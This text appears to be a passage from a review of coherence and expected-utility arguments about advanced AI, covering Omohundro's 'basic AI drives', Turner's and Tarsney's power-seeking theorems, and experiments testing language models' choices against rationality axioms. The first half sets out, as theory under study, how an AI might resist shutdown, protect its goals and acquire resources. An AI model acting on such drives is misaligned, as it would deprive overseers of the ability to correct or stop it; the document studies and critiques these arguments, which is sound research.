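Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a powerful AI's remaining inconsistencies might be too subtle for people to notice, in which case they would do well to treat it as coherent. That may be true, but it is a claim about what people can detect, which is much weaker than the claim that the system obeys the axioms. Bales reaches a similarly modest conclusion, that the risk of loss will probably push AI systems somewhat closer to expected utility maximisation. AI Impacts has published a similar view. Bales expects this push especially in situations the systems are likely to meet, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk.

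## Predicting powerful AI from the ideal

An AI system that only comes close to maximising expected utility may still be predictable in the way a strong chess program is. Someone playing against such a program can be almost certain of losing without knowing how it will happen. A player who could foresee all the program's moves would be as strong as the program, because they could play those moves themselves. Under the rating system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score 99%.

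The result of perfect play is a good guide to what will happen, even though the program doesn't play perfectly, because the program comes much closer to perfect play than its opponent does.

This kind of prediction depends on knowing the goal. An equally skilful program built to lose would produce the opposite result. The program also has to play much better than its opponent in every situation the opponent can bring about. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 of 15 games, using a tactic that another program had found by searching for weaknesses. The goal also has to be achievable. For example, no program can win at chess with a lone king against a king and queen.

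The main unknown about an AI system that nobody has built yet is its goal. One way to predict its behavior anyway is to look for outcomes that would serve almost any goal.

### Omohundro's argument

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), sets out the argument using a chess-playing robot.

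1. The robot takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Some of those actions are changes to its own software and hardware. A better algorithm improves its play for the rest of its existence, so it will want to improve itself, and it will treat any barrier as one more problem to solve.
3. A careless change might alter its goals, and a later version with different goals would do badly by the present ones. So the robot will study itself first and make its goals explicit.
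4. If it has several goals, such as playing both chess and checkers, it must weigh them against each other. Inconsistent weights can cost it resources for nothing, so it will repair its inconsistencies until it acts like an expected utility maximiser.
5. It will protect its utility function, because a version of itself that wanted something else would play less chess.
6. It will resist shutdown, because a robot that is off plays no chess.
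7. It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal.

Only the fourth step uses the axioms. Omohundro's example is a traveller with circular preferences among three cities. Markets and evolution remove only the inconsistencies that competitors are currently exploiting. A system that can inspect itself could look for every inconsistency that anyone might ever exploit, and fix those that don't take too many resources to fix. This partly answers Bales's point that exploitability does no harm without an exploiter. But the step still relies on money-pump arguments, which don't show that an agent has to give up its preferential gaps.

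Predicting that an AI will try to survive and gather resources doesn't require this step. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that an agent that wants to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. An agent that gave Allais's answers, or had a preferential gap between chess and checkers, would reach the same conclusion. It only needs to prefer playing to not playing and to understand what the off switch does. Refuting the money-pump arguments therefore does little to weaken Omohundro's most worrying predictions.

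Those predictions depend much more on what the goal is. A robot whose only goal is to win its current game has no use for more computers once it has won. A robot whose goal is for good chess to be played, by anyone, might favor being replaced by a stronger player. Omohundro noted that a robot whose goal was a high number in its internal win counter could increase the number without ever playing. Ordinary chess programs don't resist when someone closes them, because they represent nothing beyond the board.

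Even goal protection has exceptions. Omohundro listed three cases in which a system might change its utility function: the function rewards its own alteration, it takes up too much storage, or adding a desire for revenge would deter attackers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In most of these cases, the system changes its goals to serve the ones it already has.

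### Any behaviour maximises something

The axioms can't supply the missing facts about goals. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed this with a simple construction. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten steps, the agent's actual behaviour earns 10, and any other behaviour earns less. The agent therefore maximises this utility function whatever it does. By this definition, a robot that just twitches on the floor is an expected utility maximiser. If it would let someone switch it off, doing so would also maximise its utility.

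Such a robot isn't goal-directed, because it doesn't choose actions for the outcomes they lead to across varied situations. So an agent can maximise some utility function without seeking resources or resisting shutdown. Shah was arguing against the claim that intelligence alone makes a system goal-directed. People may well choose to build goal-directed systems, but that is a separate argument that needs evidence about people's choices.

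Shah's construction doesn't make the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem empty, because most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries and the construction assumes that each action has a known, certain result. Without probabilities, the axioms require little more than transitivity, and an observer who sees an agent produce one history can always put that history at the top of the agent's ranking.

The construction lets utility depend on every detail of the past, so it uses the redescription loophole. Restricting the utility function makes the theory informative again, but each restriction has its own difficulty.

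| Restriction | What it excludes | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Utility depends only on a few features of how things end up | Paying to travel in a circle, if the features are location and money | Someone has to choose the features, and a final state that records the whole past lets histories back in |
| The agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes | Explaining any behaviour by saying that the agent doesn't care what happens | Almost every other utility function is still allowed |
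| One utility function over fixed outcomes must fit many choices between lotteries | Patterns such as Allais's | An observer needs many choices and must know the agent's beliefs |
| The utility function must be much shorter than a list of the agent's actions | Shah's construction, when the behaviour has no simple pattern | There is no agreed cut-off for "much shorter" |

The restriction on length is probably the closest to what people mean by a goal. For the robot with 20 moves and imperfect signals, Shah's function may need over a million entries. Those entries only copy the robot's behaviour, so an observer has to know what it will do before writing them. The goal "win the game" takes three words, and an observer can use it to predict something about play in positions that nobody has seen before.

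The axioms don't imply any of the restrictions, so any reason to expect them of a real system has to come from how people build it. For example, a company might train a delivery robot by grading it on parcels delivered per hour. The axioms allow the robot to prefer circular routes, but training would tend to remove that preference because circles waste time.

### Grace's reply

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function. She argues that coherence can still help predict behaviour, because a consideration can make some behaviour much more likely without ruling any out.

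Grace also argues that a system can look coherent from the outside when it isn't. In one example, an assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner ends up paying $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant's choices come from wanting a better membership and wanting to save money, with weights that change from one comparison to the next, then it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change. An observer could still suppose that it wanted exactly this series of transactions.

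An inconsistent system might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to more consistent competitors. Grace suggests that the corrected system will usually resemble the original. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. After correction, it is more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to acquire an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will also waste less, so it will pursue much the same aims more effectively. Few such processes would produce a robot that cares only about its twitches.

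This is plausible for a system that already has something like preferences about the world. It is compatible with Shah's proof, which concerns only what follows from coherence. But Grace can't say how strong the pressure is, and points out that people still give Allais's answers after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions under which an inconsistent agent would change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic enough risk of loss that fixing it is a priority, want to avoid that loss, and be able to change its own preferences.

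Researchers could measure the pressure to correct an inconsistency by experiment. They could take an agent that sometimes trades fifteen blue balls for a red one and sometimes trades a red one for ten blue ones, losing five blue balls each time it does both. They could put copies of it in markets where such pairs of trades are common, rare or absent, and track the gap between the two exchange rates. The pressure is how much the gap narrows per ball lost, beyond any narrowing in the market where such pairs are absent. They could also test the agent on goods it never traded to see whether the correction spreads. To test the second half of Grace's claim, they would have to check whether the agent got better at achieving its aims in new situations as the gap closed.

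### Counting goals

Omohundro's claim that resources help with almost any goal needs a definition of "almost any". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplied one for agents in a world with a finite set of states and actions and known probabilities of moving between states. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible when a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. A γ close to 1 makes the agent patient.

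They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions R of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being there, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single step's reward. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can choose between two permanent resting places has a power of 2/3, and with nine resting places the figure is 9/10. Power in this sense is the ability to do well by a goal picked at random.

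The main argument is based on counting rearrangements of the rewards. Suppose that going left leads to room A, going right leads to a choice between rooms B and C, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms, and left is best only in the two where A gets the 3. The count is the same for any three different rewards. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the states reachable by one action contain a copy of those reachable by another, then for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as the second.

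An agent that shuts down can't reach any other state, so shutdown is rarely the best choice when rewards are rearranged among states. If a patient agent can reach 1,000 states where it could stay forever, and only one of them is shutdown, then shutdown is best in one rearrangement out of 1,000. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, replacing the game's scoring with arbitrary rewards. Most reward functions still make it best to avoid immediate death, since staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open.

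The count is weaker evidence about behaviour than it may seem. It weights every rearrangement equally, but developers don't pick rewards by shuffling them, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count also depends on how patient the agent is, since an agent that cares only about the next step has no general reason to prefer the side with more rooms. The results for patient agents concern where they end up, so gaining power on the way can be a detour for most reward functions.

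They also assume optimal policies, which real systems seldom have. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops that assumption and extends the argument to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of outcomes, and to many others that can be directed toward different outcomes by changing their settings. In the three-room example, even an agent that always sought the lowest reward would go right in four of the six cases. The tendency therefore comes mostly from the layout of the world and the shuffling of goals, and very little from the agent's rationality.

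### What random goals predict

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considered agents with randomly chosen desires, and found weaker tendencies. Such agents lean towards options that leave less to chance, protect their present desires, or keep more choices open for later. For example, if an agent can take one sure outcome or either of two coin flips, each between two further outcomes, and its five utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes the sure outcome about 38% of the time and each coin flip about 31%. This is because a coin flip's expected utility is the average of two utilities, which is less likely to be very high than a single utility is. Gallow found no general tendency to acquire resources, and concluded that these biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

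Gallow also warned that the claim that power is useful can become true by definition, as it does if power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to keep what is right in the idea of power-seeking without relying on sums of rewards or a particular kind of environment. The agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It maximises expected utility and is certain that its utilities won't change. Its utility function is random in a broad sense: no outcome is more likely than another to be liked, every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney doubts that money pumps justify assuming expected utility maximisation, but adopts it as the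 standard model.

A position in this model gives the agent a set of lotteries over final outcomes, one for each strategy it could follow. Tarsney compares positions in three ways.

| One position gives more power if | How a random agent chooses between the two |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and some more | It is more likely to choose the more powerful position |
| Its lotteries extend beyond the other's in every direction | It is almost certain to choose the more powerful position |
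| It offers more lotteries once the outcomes are relabelled | It is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, and sometimes no more likely |

When a position's lotteries extend in every direction, the agent can always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will therefore risk a bad outcome to reach that position if the risk is small enough. Survival usually counts as more power on the first comparison, since a living agent can do nothing and so bring about whatever its death would have. Free information never reduces the set of lotteries available to the agent, because the agent can ignore it.

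The comparison that relabels outcomes is closer to Turner and colleagues' counting, and Tarsney gives an example where it predicts nothing.

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, then first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, then second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, and the first is the lottery from going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. Going down therefore gives the agent more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 always goes up, and one with the opposite preference always goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

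The first two comparisons seldom apply in practice, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without information about its goals, so the theory often makes no prediction. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. For example, an agent that could give any one of three outcomes a 99% chance, with the remaining 1% split evenly between the other two, would have more power in every direction than in any position that left each outcome at least a 1% chance.

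*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an agent may not pursue power even if it would help achieve a goal, because agents have many goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. The objection fits Tarsney's model well. If an agent cares about both chess and people, seizing power may rule out the outcome in which it plays chess and nobody gets hurt. The lotteries available to it afterward would then not include all those it had before, so we can't use the theorems to predict what it will do.

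### Systems without a single aim

All these arguments treat an AI system as maximising a utility function. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton reject this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by values, that some values may not be comparable on one scale, and that a rational agent needn't maximise expected utility. They propose building AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as that of an assistant. An observer would then use the rules for bank clerks to predict that an AI bank clerk would refuse to move money without a signature, even if moving it would plainly serve the customer's interests.

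Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a good case that people could build such systems and should want to, but that isn't yet a forecast that the most capable systems will be like this. A commenter on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* suggested that imitating people and learning from their ratings might produce a system as good as the best human at every task, but that going far beyond this would require choosing actions for their consequences. We can't settle the question by looking at today's models, because developers also train them on automatically graded results. The two pictures are also compatible, since a clerk can plan ahead and still follow the rules.

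Capable systems may instead fail without aiming at anything. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that systems become less coherent as they become more intelligent, so their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. His evidence was a small survey of how people rated various animals, machines and organisations, in which the more intelligent ones tended to be rated less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, and an intelligent agent may look incoherent just because it does more things.

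Repeated trials could distinguish the two kinds of failure. Suppose the right order for a shop is 100 boxes. A system that orders 118, 120 and 122 on three runs has an average squared error of about 403, of which 400 comes from ordering 20 too many on average. One that orders 80, 100 and 120 has an average squared error of about 267, all of it from scatter. The first system behaves as if it had a slightly wrong goal, so an observer can predict which way it will err next time, whereas the second system's errors are predictable only in that they will be frequent.

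### Predictions that could fail

These arguments lead to several predictions about AI systems that experiments could refute.

- An inconsistency will shrink faster in training where it costs the system more. Grace's proposed pressure would be absent if it shrank just as fast where it cost nothing.
- As a system becomes more consistent, it will achieve its aims more reliably in unfamiliar situations. If it doesn't, coherence and goal-directedness are separate matters in practice.
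- A short utility function fitted to some of a system's choices will predict its choices in new situations better than its past habits do. If no such function can, calling the system a maximiser adds nothing.
- Agents with varied long-term goals, and no instructions about shutdown, will avoid a switch that ends their work more often than a switch that does nothing. Equal rates would count against Omohundro.
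- Across many goals, patient agents will favour actions that keep more outcomes within reach, and short-sighted agents will do so less. Turner and colleagues' results would be a poor guide to trained systems if patience made no difference.
- As systems become more capable, a growing share of their remaining error will point in a consistent direction. Sohl-Dickstein's view implies that a growing share will be scatter.

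## Experiments that test the choices of language models against the axioms

A researcher can test whether a language model chooses consistently without knowing the model's preferences, because some records of choices couldn't have come from maximising any utility function that rises with the amount of each good. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to recognise such records among purchases at different prices. Researchers have since applied his method, and simpler tests with short lists of options, to dozens of language models. Most of the models rank pairs of options fairly consistently, but a new wording or an extra option can change their answers a lot.

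### Afriat's test

Suppose an agent has an income of 10 each week and spends it all on two goods.

| Week | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 the agent could have bought the week 2 bundle for 8 and spent the other 2 on something extra. If it likes having more of each good, it must prefer the week 1 bundle. By the same reasoning, its choice in week 2 means it prefers the week 2 bundle, so the two choices contradict each other. An agent that bought 4 and 3 in week 1, then 3 and 4 in week 2, would be consistent, because each bundle would have cost 11 in the other week, which is over the budget of 10.

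The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out such contradictions, however many purchases they run through. A purchase reveals that bundle x is at least as good as bundle y if the agent bought x when it could have afforded y. If a chain of these comparisons leads from x to y, the axiom requires that the agent never bought y when x was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem states that a finite record of purchases obeys the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits it. (Concave means roughly that extra units matter less and less.)

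The theorem turns the search for a utility function into a set of inequalities. Each purchase t needs a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which is the value of an extra unit of money, such that for every other purchase s

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − amount spent on t).

In the example, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

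Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. It counts a comparison only if the rejected bundle cost less than some fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains. Here each rejected bundle cost 8 when the agent spent 10, so the index is 0.8. This means, roughly, that the agent wasted up to a fifth of its money. A trader could exploit the agent by buying each bundle for 8 at one week's prices and selling it to the agent for 10 at the other week's prices.

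*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when the choices break the axiom, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Random prices make such ties very unlikely.

Finding the best bundle can be NP-hard, as in the knapsack problem, but checking a record of purchases takes little computation because the program only looks for contradictions among bundles the agent has already bought. For 25 purchases, it calculates 600 costs and then searches for chains, which takes roughly 25³, or about 16,000, simple steps.

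### A high score for GPT-3.5

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran Afriat's test on GPT-3.5, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time. The model divided 100 points between two goods at each of 25 pairs of prices. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: payouts from two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They repeated each set of 25 choices 100 times and gave the same kinds of task to 347 Americans. The table shows the average index.

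| | Risky assets | Now or later | Self or stranger | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

A high score means little if almost any chooser would get one. Suppose an agent picks a random point on its budget line in each week of the earlier example. Its choices contradict each other only if it buys less than 3⅓ units of the cheaper good in both weeks. The chance of buying that little is 1/3 each week, so 1/9 for both, and eight in nine random choosers would pass. The economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by the share of random choosers who fail it. With Chen and colleagues' 25 budgets, 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed, so GPT-3.5's score wasn't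 luck.

An agent that always spent 50 points on each good would score a perfect 1 without weighing up the goods at all, because that rule maximises the product of the two quantities. Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that when one good's relative price doubled, GPT-3.5 cut that good's relative quantity to about a quarter, whereas an even split of points would only have halved it. But the estimates were almost the same whether the goods were meat and tomatoes or money for itself and money for a stranger. This suggests that the model's answers depended mainly on the prices and hardly at all on what the goods were.

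The test was also narrow because it used only two goods. With two goods, every longer cycle of choices includes two that contradict each other, so the experiment couldn't find an agent whose choices conflict only in groups of three or more. Andrews suggests using more goods and budgets, which costs much less with language models than with people.

GPT-3.5's consistency also depended on how the prompt presented the choices. The original prompt gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the budgets stayed the same, but the average index for dividing money with a stranger fell to 0.698. In that condition, the model tended to take relatively more of a good as its price went up. Scores also fell when the model had to pick one of eleven bundles from a list. These changes made people less consistent too, but by a smaller amount. Chen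 and colleagues speculate that the model fell back on phrases that are common in text, such as an equal split.

### When the answers vary

Because a language model's answers vary between runs, a researcher has to decide what would count as a violation of transitivity. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used two standards. Under the majority standard, the model prefers whichever option it picks more often, and these preferences must not form a cycle. Under the mixture standard, the model may draw a different ranking each time, as long as every ranking is consistent. For up to five options, this requires

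P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for every three of them.

The standards can give different results. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. These choices form a cycle under the majority standard but pass the mixture standard, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. A model could produce this pattern by imitating many writers whose rankings are each consistent but differ from one another, like the company board whose majority votes form a cycle.

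Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models pairs of gambles from classic experiments on people, in six formats and both orders. They collected 60,000 choices and made 600 statistical comparisons. Only 11 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and all 11 involved versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

This is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because a model that answered at random would pass both standards. It would choose each option in a pair with probability one half, which produces no majority cycle and satisfies the inequality. Song and colleagues also pooled the results from the two orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first option would also appear to choose each option with probability one half.

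### Choosing with a single token

Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured the effect of order directly in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model's next token counted as its choice. None of the models used a reasoning mode, so the results describe their immediate answers.

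A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. At temperature 1, the odds of the model choosing token A over token B are e raised to the difference between their logits, so a difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Buchanan and Foster treat that difference as the strength of the model's preference. They read the logits directly from seven open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. For five proprietary models, they estimated choice probabilities, mostly by asking the same question many times.

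Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Transitivity was also high. Buchanan and Foster measured how often a model that favoured A over B and B over C also favoured A over C. Random answers would score about 0.5. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. These scores average the answers to each question with the options presented in both orders, which removes any bias towards a position. A user who asks each question only once might get less consistent answers when the options are close.

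The models did much worse on two tests of features that shouldn't matter. In one, options A and B were the same portfolio. In the other, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, and checked whether this changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 1 is perfect in every column.

| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Worse third option |
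|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), trained to be nearly risk neutral | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), trained to be cautious | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 |

A score of 0.072 for identical options corresponds to picking one label about 96% of the time. For adding a worse third option, a score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, which could turn a 75% preference into a 98% one. The model would still favour the same portfolio, so the change is mostly in the strength of its preferences. Order and extra options can reverse a choice only when a model is close to indifferent.

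Economists call the requirement about extra options the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a different rule from the independence axiom that Allais challenged, which Buchanan and Foster didn't test.

In other settings, longer lists seem to change the choice itself. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay had four small open models recommend films. They broke transitivity in 5% to 13% of cases, but violated contraction consistency in 37% to 65%. Under this rule, a model that recommends a film from a long list should still recommend it when some of the other films are removed. A utility maximiser satisfies this rule because the film it ranks highest in the long list also ranks highest in the shorter one.

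Even rare preference cycles could be expensive if someone looked for them. *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) constructs money pumps from language models' circular preferences and Dutch books from their inconsistent probabilities, and proposes correcting the models' outputs afterwards. This is evidence that someone could exploit the inconsistencies if they could question a model at length and control what it is offered. As Bales argued, how much that matters in practice depends on whether anyone is in that position.

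### Installing a risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also used the portfolio choices to estimate how cautious each model was. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more caution. Every model had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011.

The difference between a β of 0.003 and a β of 0.011 is large enough to change decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between a safe portfolio with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. With β at 0.003, their utilities are about 4.6 and 7, so the agent takes the risky one. With β at 0.011, they are about 3.6 and −1, so it takes the safe one. An investor who delegates the choice without saying how much risk to take could therefore get a different portfolio depending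 on which company's model she uses.

She could also train the model to share her attitude. Buchanan and Foster picked a target β, calculated the difference in logits it implied for each pair of portfolios, and adjusted Llama 3.1 (8B) to match. They did this once with a target of 0.0001, which is nearly risk neutral, and once with 0.0045. On pairs that the models hadn't seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. (Buchanan and Foster write that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both fall slightly outside. The misses are too small to matter much.)

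As the table shows, the training almost eliminated the bias between identical options, but the cautious version became less transitive and more sensitive to a worse third option. The new pairs came from the same kind of portfolio question, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model would be equally cautious about, say, an insurance policy or a medical treatment.

### What reasoning changes

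In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) wrote questions to test all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and scored models on the share of decisions that complied. Across several model families, models with a reasoning mode scored consistently higher than models without one. They concluded that models without a reasoning mode often fail even basic requirements, and used only reasoning models to estimate utilities. Most of their detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

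With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B chose between a sure amount and a gamble almost entirely by average payoff. That rule favours a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. The model showed little sign of the loss aversion common in people, and it weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities.

The axioms allow caution about risk, so they don't require an agent to maximise its average payoff. Tak and colleagues therefore found two separate effects of reasoning: it made the models more coherent, and it moved them towards one particular attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster's models were all risk averse, but those models had to answer immediately and the questions were different, so the results don't conflict.

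Reasoning didn't remove ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Qwen3-4B usually chose a bet with a 50% chance of winning over a similar bet with unknown odds. A model can do this and still score well on the four axioms, because they apply only to lotteries with stated probabilities. But ambiguity aversion conflicts with Savage's theory. Suppose a bag contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and an agent prefers betting on a fair coin to betting on either colour. Under Savage's theory, the agent would have to give each colour a probability below one half, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

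A single choice can't show this conflict, because the agent might think the unknown odds are poor. The experimenter has to offer bets on both colours to rule that out. Some theorists think ambiguity aversion is reasonable when an agent doesn't know the odds, so Andrews suggests a test might use weaker axioms that allow it.

Qwen3-4B's minimum price for selling an object was lower than the maximum it would pay to buy it, the reverse of the usual human pattern. It also required less compensation for longer delays, although the larger Qwen3-8B mostly required more. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it turned down nearly every gamble, but instructions to express emotions lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model's preferences can therefore differ greatly between two prompts even when it is fairly coherent under each.

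### Why more advanced models can look less rational

The results in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) seem to show the opposite. The researchers gave twelve models from 2022 to 2024 sixteen classic questions that psychologists have used to study human biases. On the ten questions about beliefs, more advanced models gave more rational answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two correctly. On the six questions about preferences, more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus mostly made the usual human choice on four of the six, and the older Claude 2 did so on only one.

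In the first part of one preference question, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same all 100 times. Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both.

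The most important difference between the two experiments is probably that Bini and colleagues didn't use a reasoning mode. They asked for a brief explanation, but their answer format put the choice first. A language model writes its tokens in order, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the choice. Bini and colleagues also studied the effect of using newer and larger models, while Tak and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning. Both trends could be real if newer models give more humanlike answers at first and reasoning then corrects some of them.

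Bini and colleagues' data offer some support for this. They asked the models to label their own reasoning as intuitive or analytical, and answers labeled "analytical" were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. But a model's description of its own reasoning may be wrong, and the models might use the "analytical" label more often on questions they find easy. Telling the models to act as rational investors helped by only about 4 percentage points on preference questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help on the three questions tested. Adding a summary of human biases, with a warning to avoid them, made the answers considerably less rational.

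The choice of questions may matter too, because Bini and colleagues used famous problems, and a model may have read many accounts of how people answer them. The researchers suggest a different cause, that training on human ratings pushes models towards human preferences, but they didn't test it.

The scoring was also stricter than the axioms. It counted an answer to the two-part question as rational only if the model took the certain amount both times. An agent that gambled both times would be just as consistent, because expected utility theory allows a taste for risk. The strict scoring can't explain the human-like answers, though, since switching between the two parts is inconsistent for any agent that cares only about its final wealth.

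The two experiments have mixed results on the topics they share. Both found ambiguity aversion, and all four of the leading models that Bini and colleagues tested preferred known odds every time. On loss aversion, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the usual human answer, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never did, and Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion with reasoning on. The best test would be to ask the same models the same questions, in both original and reworded form, with reasoning on and off.

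### Limits of testing with menus

Forced choices reveal very little about completeness, the axiom at the centre of the dispute over money pumps. Buchanan and Foster's completeness score is the share of answers that name one of the listed options, so it measures whether a model follows instructions. Allowing "indifferent" as an answer doesn't solve the problem. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. Its response went back and forth for several paragraphs, repeatedly noted that the interest rate was unknown, and ended with "Indifferent". That answer could have reflected a preferential gap rather than indifference. An experimenter could test this by raising the later payment to $106 and checking whether the model then chose it.

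Isolated questions also can't test policies such as Thornley's, which protect an agent from money pumps by barring it from choosing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in a separate session, so their models had no earlier offers to take into account. A model whose choices formed a cycle across separate sessions might refuse the last trade if all the offers came in one conversation.

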